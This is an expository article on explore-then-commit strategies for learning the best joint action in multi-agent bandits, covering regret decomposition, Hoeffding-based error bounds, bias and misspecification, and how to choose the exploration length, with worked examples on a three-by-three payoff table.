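# Exploring first, then exploiting: how exploration length trades off against estimation error in learning the best joint action

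## What does it mean to learn the best joint action by exploring first?

Explore-then-commit is a method for learning which of several options has the highest average payoff when each trial gives only a noisy measurement. A decision-maker tries all the options for a while, picks the one with the highest observed average, and repeats it in every remaining round. The method also applies to a group of agents whose payoff depends on all their actions together, in which case each option is a combination of actions. The hard part is deciding when to stop exploring. Longer exploration uses more rounds on poor options, but stopping too early can lead to a poor choice that lowers the payoff in every round that follows.

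The method belongs to the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently.

### Agents, joint actions and regret

There are n agents, each with a finite set of actions. In each round, all agents simultaneously choose one action each, and the list of their choices is a joint action. The number of joint actions, N, is the product of the sizes of the agents' action sets, so two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon.

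Each joint action a has a fixed mean payoff μ(a) that the agents do not know. Each time they play a, they receive a random payoff between 0 and 1 with that mean, independent of earlier rounds. In the simplest version, which *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithm for Bernoulli Rewards* (2026) uses, the payoff is 1 with probability μ(a) and 0 otherwise. The agents then learn very little from a single round, because even a joint action with mean 0.8 gives a payoff of 0 one time in five.

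The agents want to maximise their welfare together, which may be one payoff that they all share or a combination of their separate payoffs. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, define welfare as a weighted sum, W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a), where uᵢ(a) is agent i's own payoff and wᵢ is its weight. With a shared payoff, W(a) is μ(a).

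After each round, the agents learn the payoff of the joint action they played but nothing about the other joint actions. This is called bandit feedback. An investor, by contrast, can see from the day's prices what the stocks they didn't buy would have earned. Under bandit feedback, the agents can learn about a joint action only by playing it and accepting its payoff.

Write μ* for the highest mean. The gap of a joint action is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the expected welfare lost each time the agents play it. "The gap", without qualification, means the gap of the second-best joint action. Regret adds these losses up over the whole of play:

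R(T) = Tμ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)] = Σ Δ(a) · E[number of rounds in which the agents play a].

Here a₁, …, a_T are the joint actions played in rounds 1 to T, and E is the expected value. The benchmark is to play the best joint action in every round, as someone who knew the means from the start would. Slivkins explains that regret is measured against this benchmark because some problems offer higher payoffs than others no matter which actions are played, so total payoff alone is a poor test of how well a method learns.

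A small example makes the definitions concrete. Two agents have three actions each and share one noisy payoff, with these means:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Agent 1 plays 3** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The best joint action is (3,3), and the gap between it and the runner-up, (1,1), is 0.1. Agents who played (1,1) for 10,000 rounds would have a regret of 1,000. Playing each of the nine joint actions once gives a regret of 3.0: 0.1 for (1,1), 0.3 for each of the three cells with mean 0.5, and 0.5 for each of the four cells with mean 0.3.

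### The algorithm

With a horizon T and N joint actions, the procedure has three steps.

1. Before play, the agents fix a number m and an order in which to go through the joint actions.
2. They play every joint action m times, which takes K = mN rounds, and record the average payoff of each.
3. They select the joint action with the highest average, breaking ties by a rule agreed in advance, and play it in all the remaining T − K rounds.

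The second step is the exploration phase, which has length K, and the third is the exploitation phase. If the agents select a joint action that is not the best one, they have misidentified the best joint action and cannot correct the mistake later in the procedure.

Since K does not depend on the data, this is fixed-length exploration. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, use "explore-then-commit" to also include strategies that explore until the results look decisive and then settle permanently on one choice. They contrast both kinds with fully sequential strategies, which may return to any action at any time. In their example of explore-then-commit, a company shows visitors two website layouts during a test period, then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month.

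Agents can also explore at random instead of in a fixed order. Kiremitci and colleagues have each agent pick actions at random for K rounds, so each joint action comes up about K/N times, though the exact count varies by chance.

### Why the agents must learn the combination

Agents can miss the best joint action if each one tracks only the payoffs of its own actions and ignores what its partner chose. Suppose both agents in the example choose at random during exploration, and agent 1 averages the payoffs it received under each of its three actions. The average is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.50 for action 1, 0.43 for action 2 and 0.47 for action 3. Because the table is symmetric, agent 2 gets the same averages. Both pick action 1, and together they earn 0.7 a round instead of 0.8.

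In a sense, more exploration makes this worse. The separate averages get closer to 0.50 and 0.47, so the agents become more certain of the wrong choice. The averages accurately estimate how well each action does with a partner who plays at random, but the partner stops playing at random once exploration ends.

Action 3 is worth playing only with a partner who plays it often enough. If the partner plays action 3 with probability q and divides the rest equally between the other two, action 1 yields 0.6 − 0.3q on average and action 3 yields 0.3 + 0.5q. Action 3 is therefore better than action 1 only when q is above 3/8, but a partner choosing uniformly at random has q = 1/3. Once the agents are playing (1,1), they can improve only by switching at the same time, because an agent who switches alone lowers the shared payoff to 0.5 with action 2 or 0.3 with action 3.

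Li, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits*, analyse a starker table of the same kind. Two players have three actions each. The payoff is 1 if both play their third action, 0.9 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither player knows that anyone else is involved, and each gradually shifts probability towards actions that have paid well. The third action has a higher average payoff than the others only when the partner plays it more than 9/19 of the time (about 47 per cent), but players who start out choosing uniformly play it only a third of the time. Li and colleagues proved that if the adjustments are suitably small and shrink over time, such players settle permanently on the 0.9 outcome with probability at least one half, however long play lasts.

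Scoring each agent's actions separately would work if the shared payoff were a sum of one contribution from each agent. The partner's contribution would then add the same amount to all of an agent's averages, so the averages would still rank its actions correctly. But agents who do not know the payoff table cannot tell in advance whether it has this form, so the safe course is to keep one average for each of the nine joint actions.

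To do that, every agent has to know which joint action produced which payoff. *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) shows that a timetable is enough, even when agents cannot see one another's choices. For example, agent 1 plays action 1 for three rounds while agent 2 plays actions 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Agent 1 then moves on to action 2 while agent 2 repeats the cycle, and so on. Because both agents know the timetable and see the common payoff, they compute the same average for each joint action and agree on which has the highest average.

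Chang and colleagues point out that agents who always have the same information are in effect a single decision-maker with N options. Results about one gambler and N slot machines therefore carry over to groups. The equivalence fails when each agent sees only its own payoff. If one agent concludes that (3,3) is best and the other that (1,1) is, they play (3,1) or (1,3) and earn 0.3.

### How averages approach the truth

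Exploration works because the average of repeated samples approaches the true mean. If each payoff has variance σ², the average of m independent payoffs has variance σ²/m, so its typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is σ/√m. Halving that error takes four times as many trials. A payoff between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the typical error is at most 0.1 after 25 trials, 0.05 after 100 and 0.01 after 2,500.

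The typical error is not quite what the agents need, because they go wrong when an average strays unusually far. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For m independent payoffs in [0,1] with mean μ, and any ε > 0,

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The proof starts with the chance that the average exceeds μ by at least ε. For any λ > 0, this is the chance that exp(λ · (sum of the m deviations from μ)) is at least exp(λmε). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so the chance here is at most exp(−λmε) times the expected value of the exponential. Because the payoffs are independent, that expected value is a product of m equal factors, and for payoffs in [0,1] each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). This gives the bound exp(−λmε + mλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals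 exp(−2mε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

In the running example, the agents rank (3,3) and (1,1) correctly if both averages are off by less than 0.05, half the gap, because the first is then above 0.75 and the second below it. With m = 1,000 trials of a joint action, the probability that its average is off by 0.05 or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 per cent. With 2,000 trials it is at most 2e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 11,000. Doubling the number of trials shrinks the typical error by less than a third, but it lowers this bound by a factor of about 150.

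The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution on [0,1]. At m = 100 it gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. At m = 1,000 the bound is 1.3 per cent, but if a payoff is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its sample average misses the true mean by 0.05 or more only about once in ten thousand attempts.

Solving the inequality for the margin of error shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the mean. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.051. Slivkins chooses the margin √(2 ln T/m). The average differs from the mean by more than this with probability at most 2/T⁴, which is so small that we can almost ignore those cases in the analysis.

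Constants differ between papers because their assumptions about noise differ. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (2026), for instance, allows unbounded payoffs whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. The exponent is then −mε²/2, and the same guarantee takes four times as many trials.

The number of samples must not depend on the payoffs. Slivkins describes a learner who tries an option twice and tries it a third time only if both payoffs were zero. Given that there were exactly two samples, at least one payoff must be nonzero, so the two are not independent draws. Fixed-length exploration on a timetable avoids this problem because m is set before anyone sees a payoff. Strategies that use the data to decide when to stop need a more careful argument.

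### From clinical trials to groups of agents

Statisticians came to the two-phase idea through the design of experiments. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered how an experimenter should divide a fixed number of observations between two populations. The best division depends on how variable each population is, so the experimenter might first draw a preliminary sample of size m from each. Increasing m tends to improve the estimates of variability but leaves fewer observations to allocate using them. Robbins called this kind of dilemma "characteristic of all sequential design problems".

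The same paper poses the problem now called the two-armed bandit: a player tosses two coins of unknown bias n times in total and wins a dollar for each head. Robbins's solution spreads exploration out rather than doing it all first. It forces a toss of each coin at certain, increasingly rare rounds and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far, so the loss per toss tends to zero. Lattimore and Szepesvari (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, observe that spreading out exploration helps when the horizon is unknown, but see no reason to delay it when the horizon is known.

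The two-phase form developed in medicine. In 1963, Francis Anscombe proposed a model for clinical trials while reviewing a book on sequential medical trials. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) sets it out in full. A known number of patients will each receive one of two treatments. Doctors test the treatments on pairs of patients, giving one treatment to each, and stop when the evidence warrants it. They then give all remaining patients the treatment that appears better. Anscombe aimed to minimise expected regret over all the patients, including those in the trial.

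In *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, Colton (1963) studied trials whose size is fixed in advance as well as sequential ones. Colton counted only the harm of giving patients the inferior treatment, during the trial or after it, instead of following the usual practice of deriving the trial size from conventional error rates. Colton found that the best fixed-size trial never includes more than a third of the patients.

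The current names are recent. Garivier and colleagues credit the name "explore-then-commit" to Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016). *Batched Bandit Problems*, the paper they cite, was also motivated by clinical trials, where results arrive in batches. Slivkins calls the fixed-length version "explore-first", and Lattimore and Szepesvari list "forced sampling" and "explore-then-exploit" as other names.

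Early work on multi-player bandits, which have several decision-makers instead of one, studied wireless users looking for free channels. Two users on the same channel interfere and typically both get nothing, so the task is to match users to channels. Chang and colleagues studied the more general case in which the payoff can depend in any way on the whole combination of actions, as in the three-by-three table above.

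## Why does regret split into an exploration part and an exploitation part?

Regret is a sum of one expected loss per round, so cutting it after any round gives two smaller sums. With fixed-length exploration the natural place to cut is after round K, because from then on the agents play a single joint action. Call it â. Its loss per round, Δ(â), never changes, so

R(T) = E[Δ(a₁) + … + Δ(a_K)] + (T − K) · E[Δ(â)].

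This is an exact identity. The expectation in the last term is over the noise in the exploration payoffs, which determines which joint action looks best.

In the three-by-three example with T = 100,000 and m = 1,000 trials of each joint action, exploration lasts K = 9,000 rounds. Playing each joint action once loses 3.0 in total, so exploration loses 3,000 whatever payoffs the agents observe. They lose nothing more if they then settle on (3,3), but if they settle on (1,1), they lose 0.1 in each of the remaining 91,000 rounds, or another 9,100.

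Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, call E[Δ(â)] simple regret and study it without the exploration part. Their example is a cosmetics company that compares several formulas for a cream before putting one on sale. Only the quality of the product it sells matters, so testing a poor formula does no more harm than testing a good one. In a trial on severely ill patients, the exploration part matters too.

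### The exploration part

The regret in each round is at most the largest gap, Δ_max, so the exploration part is at most K · Δ_max. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, this is at most K, the bound Slivkins uses.

In the example, the true loss is 3.0/9 = 1/3 per round, so the bound K = 9,000 is three times the true total of 3,000. Using the largest gap, 0.5, would give a bound of 4,500. The agents can't rely on either smaller figure before play because both depend on the means they are trying to learn. In some games, K is close to the true loss. If one of nine joint actions always gave a reward of 1 and the rest always gave 0, equal exploration would lose 8/9 per round.

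### From estimation error to loss

The exploitation part is harder to bound because it depends on which joint action the agents choose. One route goes through the accuracy of their estimates. Write μ̂(a) for the average payoff of a during exploration and a* for the best joint action. Suppose every average is within r of the true mean. Then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − r ≥ μ̂(a*) − r
  ≥ μ(a*) − 2r.

The middle step in the first line holds because the agents chose â for having the highest average. The other two steps use the accuracy of the estimates. So Δ(â) ≤ 2r, and the exploitation part is at most 2r(T − K).

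The factor of 2 is needed because the agents can underestimate the best joint action and overestimate another at the same time. With r = 0.05, the averages for (3,3) and (1,1) could both be 0.75, and breaking the tie in favor of (1,1) would lose 0.1, exactly 2r. With any smaller r, the agents are sure to choose (3,3), so the loss is zero and the lemma's bound is higher than the actual loss.

The factor of 2 also depends on the agents comparing all the averages directly. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem…* (Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal, 2026) studies how to divide indivisible items among agents. Finding the best division is computationally hard even when the values are known, so the method passes its estimates to an approximate optimiser, which guarantees about 63 per cent of the best welfare when the estimates are exact. With errors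 of up to ε, the guarantee falls by (4MI + 2M)ε, where M is the number of agents and I the number of items. For three agents and five items, that is a loss of 66ε, compared with 2ε under direct comparison.

### The good event and the union bound

The lemma assumes that all N averages are accurate at once. Checking only the highest average would not be enough, because it may be highest partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 joint actions all have mean 0.5 and the agents try each one 100 times, with payoffs of 0 or 1. A typical average is off by 0.05, but the highest will usually be around 0.66. So although each average is an unbiased estimate on its own, the highest is likely to be too high.

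So the proof sets aside a "good event" (Slivkins calls it the clean event) on which every average lies within r of its mean. The union bound controls how often this fails: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each failure by 2 exp(−2mr²), so

P(at least one of the N averages is off by more than r) ≤ 2N exp(−2mr²).

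To make this at most δ, take r = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)). Covering many joint actions costs surprisingly little accuracy, because N appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 trials each and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.051 for a single average, 0.061 for all nine in the example and 0.098 for a million. (The million would of course need a billion rounds of exploration.)

On the bad event the lemma gives no protection, and the agents might choose anything. But they still lose at most 1 per round, so the bad event adds at most T times its probability to regret. Altogether,

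R(T) ≤ K + 2r(T − K) + T · P(bad event).

Choosing a wider margin shrinks the last term but increases the main one. Pokhriyal and colleagues use the margin √(ln T/(2m)), and each average's error exceeds it with probability at most 2/T. If the agents try N joint actions, the bad event adds at most 2N to regret, or 18 in the example. Slivkins's margin is twice as wide, which makes the last term smaller than a trillionth but doubles the main term from about 13,800 to 27,600 over the 91,000 exploitation rounds. The narrower margin is clearly better here. It might not be with far more joint actions, since 2N is negligible only when the horizon T is much larger than N.

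Even the better of these bounds is about 22,800 with the exploration part included, while the actual regret is very close to 3,000. Slivkins acknowledges that the good-event method usually gives worse constants than a more careful treatment of the probabilities. The method is simpler, though, because after defining the event one can reason as though the estimates had no randomness in them.

### From misidentification to loss

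The other route asks how often the agents choose wrongly. A correct choice loses nothing and a wrong one loses at most Δ_max per round, so

E[Δ(â)] ≤ Δ_max · P(â is not the best joint action).

The agents choose an inferior joint action a only if its average is at least that of a*. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two averages, bounds the chance of this by exp(−mΔ(a)²). Another union bound, over the N − 1 inferior joint actions, bounds the chance of choosing any inferior joint action by the sum of these terms.

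In the example, nearly all of the sum comes from (1,1), whose term is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000. The next-best joint actions have gaps of 0.3 and contribute e⁻⁹⁰ each. The exploitation part is therefore at most 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰ × 91,000, or about 2, compared with 13,800 using the error route.

This route does badly when the runner-up is close. If (1,1) had a mean of 0.799, even 1,000 trials would barely separate it from (3,3), and the bound on the chance of a mistake would be 0.999. Multiplying by the largest gap then charges the agents 0.5 per round for a mistake that really costs 0.001. Bubeck and colleagues make this complaint about any right-or-wrong criterion: it takes no account of how close the chosen option comes to the best. Their remedy is to weight each possible mistake by its own gap:

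E[Δ(â)] ≤ Σ Δ(a) · exp(−mΔ(a)²).

The table compares the bounds as the mean of (1,1) moves closer to 0.8, with everything else fixed. Each entry is the loss per exploitation round after 1,000 trials of each joint action. The column of actual losses assumes payoffs of 0 or 1.

| Gap between (3,3) and (1,1) | Actual expected loss | Error bound | Largest gap × chance of a mistake | Mistakes weighted by their own gaps |
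|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.000001 | 0.152 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.152 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The bound that uses the largest gap is tighter than the error bound when that gap exceeds about 0.035, and looser below that. The weighted version is tighter than both in every row. But the agents can evaluate the weighted version only if they know the gaps, whereas the error bound requires only T, N and m, so the error bound is more useful for planning.

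The actual loss is greatest in the third row. When the gap is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little, and when it is large, the agents rarely choose wrongly. For a single rival, the term Δ exp(−mΔ²) peaks at Δ = 1/√(2m), or 0.022 here. Two rates that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. For any fixed set of means, the expected loss falls exponentially as m grows. But the worst gap changes with m, and the loss at that gap shrinks only like 1/√m.

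Bubeck and colleagues use this observation to derive a bound that doesn't require knowing the gaps. They choose a threshold, bound the loss from joint actions with smaller gaps by the threshold itself, and bound the loss from the rest with the exponential terms. With the threshold at √(ln N/m), the total is at most 2√(ln N/m), or 0.094 in the example. They also proved that no method of exploring for K rounds can guarantee a loss below √(N/K)/20 for all possible means. So apart from constants and the logarithm, equal exploration is as good as any other method in the worst case.

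Playing promising joint actions more often while exploring can reduce the regret from exploration, but it can also make the final choice worse. Bubeck and colleagues showed that if the regret during exploration grows only logarithmically with K, then for some arrangements of the payoffs the loss of the final choice can't fall faster than a power of K, whereas equal exploration makes it fall exponentially. This result applies to long exploration. For short or moderate lengths, they found that a strategy that favours promising options can make the better final choice.

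When exploration has a fixed length and tries each joint action equally often, more trials raise the exploration part of regret and lower the bounds on the exploitation part. The next step is to minimise the sum of the two parts, but the argument so far rests on several premises that may fail.

### Fixed means and a choice that stands

The factor T − K is correct only if the mean payoffs do not change. Suppose the mean of (3,3) falls to 0.6 just after exploration ends. Although the agents measured it accurately, they will now earn 0.1 less per round than (1,1) would give them, for as long as they repeat (3,3). If each mean can drift by up to d from the value the agents measured, the lemma still holds with r + d in place of r. The drift can then add 2d to the regret per round, which calls for a different exploration schedule.

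The factor also assumes that the agents never revise their choice. If they can switch again, the exploitation part becomes a sum of losses that may differ from round to round. This sum could be smaller, because agents who chose (1,1) when its average was 0.78 by chance would see payoffs averaging 0.7 over thousands of later rounds and might go back to (3,3). It could also be larger if a run of unlucky payoffs made them leave (3,3).

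A subtler problem arises when the data decide when exploration ends. The length is then a random number τ, and the agents may be more likely to choose wrongly in the runs that stop early, which leave the most rounds in which to repeat the mistake. The expected loss is no longer the expected number of remaining rounds times the expected loss per round. Garivier and colleagues get round this for two options by counting all T rounds as exposed to a mistake. If the agents alternate between the options and stop by round T at the latest,

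Δ · E[τ]/2 ≤ R(T) ≤ Δ · E[τ]/2 + Δ · T · P(wrong choice).

Half of the exploration rounds go to the worse option, which gives the term on the left. So regret still splits into two parts, but as a pair of inequalities.

### Biased estimates

More trials reduce random error and leave systematic error untouched. Suppose the average for a approaches μ(a) + b(a) instead of μ(a), where no b(a) is larger than b in size. The total error of each estimate is then at most r + b, and the lemma gives

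(T − K) · E[Δ(â)] ≤ 2r(T − K) + 2b(T − K) + T · P(bad event).

Longer exploration shrinks r, but it does nothing to b. The middle term stays proportional to the number of exploitation rounds.

The harm from a bias depends on which joint actions it affects. Adding 0.06 to every average does no harm because the ranking stays the same. Adding 0.06 to (1,1) and subtracting 0.06 from (3,3) reverses the top two, since their averages now approach 0.76 and 0.74. The agents then lose 0.1 per round, and longer exploration makes this mistake more likely. If the bias is 0.04 instead of 0.06, the ranking stays correct, but the apparent gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02. The exponent in the misidentification bound contains the square of the gap, so the agents need 25 times as many trials for the same reliability.

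If observed payoffs can be biased by up to b, no strategy, even a fully sequential one, can in general guarantee regret below bT. Suppose the agents see payoffs averaging 0.75 for both (1,1) and (3,3), and know only that the bias is at most b = 0.05. The true means could be 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.7. The data look the same in both cases, so any strategy plays the same way in both. In each round, it therefore plays the wrong joint action in at least one case and loses at least 0.1 there. The regrets in the two cases add up to at least 0.1T, so one of them is at least 0.05T, which is bT.

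Bias often comes from simplifying the payoff table. In the example, agents who assume the shared payoff is a sum of separate contributions have five numbers to learn instead of nine. But if they explore equally and fit the sum by least squares, their estimates approach 0.53 for (1,1) and 0.47 for (3,3), so they make the same mistake as agents who average only their own actions' payoffs.

Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the family of models under consideration. The standard measure, ε, is the largest error in the best-fitting model. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a regret term of order εT is then unavoidable. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a larger term, ε√d · T, for linear models with d features in which the available options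 can change from round to round. Simplification may not reduce the number of trials needed, either. According to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), if the possible error exceeds a threshold set by the true means, the minimum number of trials is the same as with no model.

These results allow the model to be wrong about any option, including the best one. Liu and colleagues assume instead that the error for each option is at most a fraction ρ < 1 of that option's gap. The model must be exact at the best option, whose gap is zero, but may be badly wrong about poor ones. An option with gap Δ looks better than it is by at most ρΔ, so it still appears at least (1 − ρ)Δ worse than the best. They proved that regret can then grow roughly as √T, provided that ρ is below a limit that shrinks as the number of features grows. The additive model in the example fails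 this condition because its largest error is at the best option, (3,3).

Sometimes the feedback is biased. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee that is made up of its past hires and favours people like them. In one version, the committee perceives a group's value as its true value multiplied by its share of past hires. Suppose two groups have true values of 0.4 and 0.6. If the weaker group has 70 per cent of the hires, the committee perceives its value as 0.28 and the stronger group's as 0.18. It then hires more of the weaker group, which raises that group's perceived value further. Faw and colleagues proved that a standard fully sequential strategy, which always picks the option with the highest plausible value, can have regret proportional to T in this model.

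Exploring the groups equally breaks the loop. When each group gets half of the hires, they appear to be worth 0.2 and 0.3, which puts them in the right order but halves the true gap. With N groups, the apparent gap is the true gap divided by N, so ranking them as reliably takes about N² times as many trials of each. Dividing the feedback by the known share would restore the true values on average, but it would also increase the variance, by a factor of a hundred for a group with a tenth of the hires. Faw and colleagues instead try the groups in turn and drop any that fall clearly behind. When the horizon is known and long enough, this method's regret grows only logarithmically with T, even though the committee never observes a true value.

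## How long should the exploration phase be?

The agents can choose the exploration length K before play by minimizing a bound on total regret. This choice depends mainly on how fast the loss per exploitation round falls as exploration gets longer.

### Minimising the bound

Let each exploration round cost at most 1. After K of them, let each exploitation round cost at most b·K^(−p), where b and p are positive. Charging this for all T rounds instead of T − K makes the bound slightly larger and the algebra much simpler. With B = bT, the total is

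f(K) = K + B·K^(−p).

Its derivative, 1 − pB·K^(−p−1), is negative for small K and positive for large K. It is zero only at

K* = (pB)^(1/(1+p)).

There, the exploitation part B·K*^(−p) equals K*/p, so the smallest possible value of the bound is (1 + 1/p)K*.

Lengthening exploration by 1 per cent raises the loss from exploration by 1 per cent and lowers the loss from exploitation by about p per cent. At the optimum these changes cancel, so the loss from exploration is p times the loss from exploitation. The two losses are equal only if p = 1.

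Since B is proportional to T, both K* and the minimum grow like T^(1/(1+p)). The case where the loss falls exponentially requires a separate calculation, but its result fits in the same table.

| Loss per exploitation round falls like | Best K grows like | Regret bound grows like | Exploration's share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| K^(−1/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 1/4 |
| K^(−1/2) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 1/3 |
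| K^(−1) | √T | √T | 1/2 |
| e^(−cK) | ln T | ln T | nearly all, for large T |

Many proofs choose the K that makes the two parts equal, rather than using calculus to minimise their sum. The resulting bound is at most twice the best one. Let v be the value of each part at this K, so that the total is 2v. A shorter exploration phase makes the exploitation part larger than v, and a longer one makes the exploration part larger than v, so no choice of K brings the total below v.

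If the loss from each exploration round is at most A instead of 1, the best length becomes (pB/A)^(1/(1+p)), so exploration should last longer when A is smaller.

### Planning without knowing the gaps

Agents who know nothing about the gaps can use the error bound, under which each exploitation round costs at most 2r. With Slivkins's margin, r = √(2 ln T/m), and m = K/N, the total is

K + 2T·√(2N ln T/K).

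This is the general problem with p = 1/2 and B = 2T√(2N ln T). (B now grows slightly faster than T, because of the logarithm.) The solution is

K* = T^(2/3)·(2N ln T)^(1/3),

and the bound is three times K*. This is the explore-first theorem, which Slivkins states without the constant: regret is at most of order T^(2/3)(N ln T)^(1/3), whatever the means.

For the three-by-three example with T = 1,000,000, the steps are:

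1. N = 9 and ln T ≈ 13.8, so 2N ln T ≈ 249 and B ≈ 2,000,000 × 15.8, or about 31.5 million.
2. K* = (B/2)^(2/3) ≈ 62,900, which is about 6,990 trials of each joint action.
3. The margin of error is then 0.063, so exploitation costs at most 0.126 per round, or about 125,800 in all.
4. Adding the two parts gives a regret bound of about 188,700.

Slivkins instead makes the two parts equal, which in the example gives K ≈ 99,800 and a bound of about 199,700, only 6 per cent above the minimum. The choice of margin matters more. Pokhriyal and colleagues use a margin half as wide, which halves B and multiplies both K* and the minimum bound by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The agents would then explore for about 39,600 rounds, with a bound of about 118,900.

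A bound of 188,700 is still weak, since agents who played (1,1) in every round without exploring would lose only 100,000. But they would have to pick (1,1) by luck, while the bound holds for every payoff table with nine entries. In this table, agents who follow the plan actually lose about 21,000, nearly all of it during exploration, because after trying each joint action 6,990 times they almost never confuse (1,1) with (3,3).

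The guarantee is empty for short horizons, because regret can never exceed T and, with nine joint actions, the bound of 3K* is larger than T until T reaches about 4,000. Exploration takes up a smaller share of longer horizons: 25 per cent of 10,000 rounds, 6.3 per cent of a million and 1.5 per cent of a hundred million.

The T^(2/3) rate appears wherever estimation error shrinks like 1/√K and the loss per round is proportional to that error. In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025), payoffs depend on a hidden state that changes over time. Exploring for about T^(2/3) rounds leaves an error of about T^(−1/3), so the loss over T rounds is again about T^(2/3). The estimates also ignore effects from more than L rounds back, which causes a systematic error that longer exploration would not remove. Since those effects fade geometrically, an L proportional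 to ln T is enough to make this error negligible.

*Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization* (2025) gives the same T^(2/3) rate for a bidder who wants up to k identical items in a uniform-price auction. The bidder explores for (kT)^(2/3) rounds. Each of these rounds can add up to k to the regret, instead of 1, so the regret bound is of order k^(5/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

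Some quantities are harder to estimate. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who must learn how to influence people who have their own information. Its bound grows like T^(3/4), which is the rate for p = 1/3. When an error shrinks like K^(−1/3), halving it takes eight times as much exploration instead of four.

### Planning with a known gap

Knowing the gaps changes the problem, because the chance of misidentification falls exponentially. If the bound is K + T·e^(−cK), its derivative is zero when cT·e^(−cK) = 1, which gives

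K* = (1/c)·ln(cT),

with a minimum of (1/c)(ln(cT) + 1). The exploitation part is 1/c however long play lasts. A longer horizon raises the stakes of a mistake, and the agents respond by exploring just long enough to keep the expected loss from mistakes constant. If cT is below 1, the formula gives a negative length, meaning that the horizon is too short for exploration to pay.

In the running example, suppose the agents know that the eight inferior joint actions have one gap of 0.1, three of 0.3 and four of 0.5, but not which is which. Trying everything once costs exactly 3.0. Of the possible mistakes, only choosing (1,1) matters, so the bound after m trials of each is

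3m + 1,000,000 × 0.1 × e^(−m/100).

The derivative is zero when e^(−m/100) = 0.003, so m = 100·ln(333) ≈ 581 and K ≈ 5,230. Exploration loses about 1,743 and exploitation at most 300, for a total of about 2,040. If the horizon were ten times as long, the agents would need only 230 more trials of each joint action, and the bound on the exploitation loss would still be 300.

That plan requires knowing every gap. Agents who know only that each gap is at least 0.1 must allow for the possibility that all eight other joint actions have gaps that small, and that each exploration round loses up to 1. Their bound is then 9m + 800,000·e^(−m/100). It is smallest at m ≈ 679, where K ≈ 6,110 and the bound is about 7,000. This is still 27 times lower than the bound for agents who know nothing about the gaps.

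*SGD with Dependent Data* (2026) notes, for a regression model of payoffs, that when the gap is known, exploration becomes unnecessary once every estimation error is at most half the gap. This condition guarantees a correct choice, but meeting it can take many trials. With Slivkins's margin, the errors are sure to be below 0.05 (outside the bad event) only after about 11,050 trials of each joint action, which means a loss of 33,000 in the example. The 581-trial plan carries a chance of up to 0.3 per cent of choosing (1,1) and repeating it for the rest of play.

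Even 581 trials are too many for these payoffs, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the risk. If payoffs are 0 or 1, the optimum under a normal approximation is about 306 trials of each joint action. Expected regret is then about 1,120, compared with about 1,750 for 581 trials. Choosing K to minimise a bound is therefore safe but usually not optimal.

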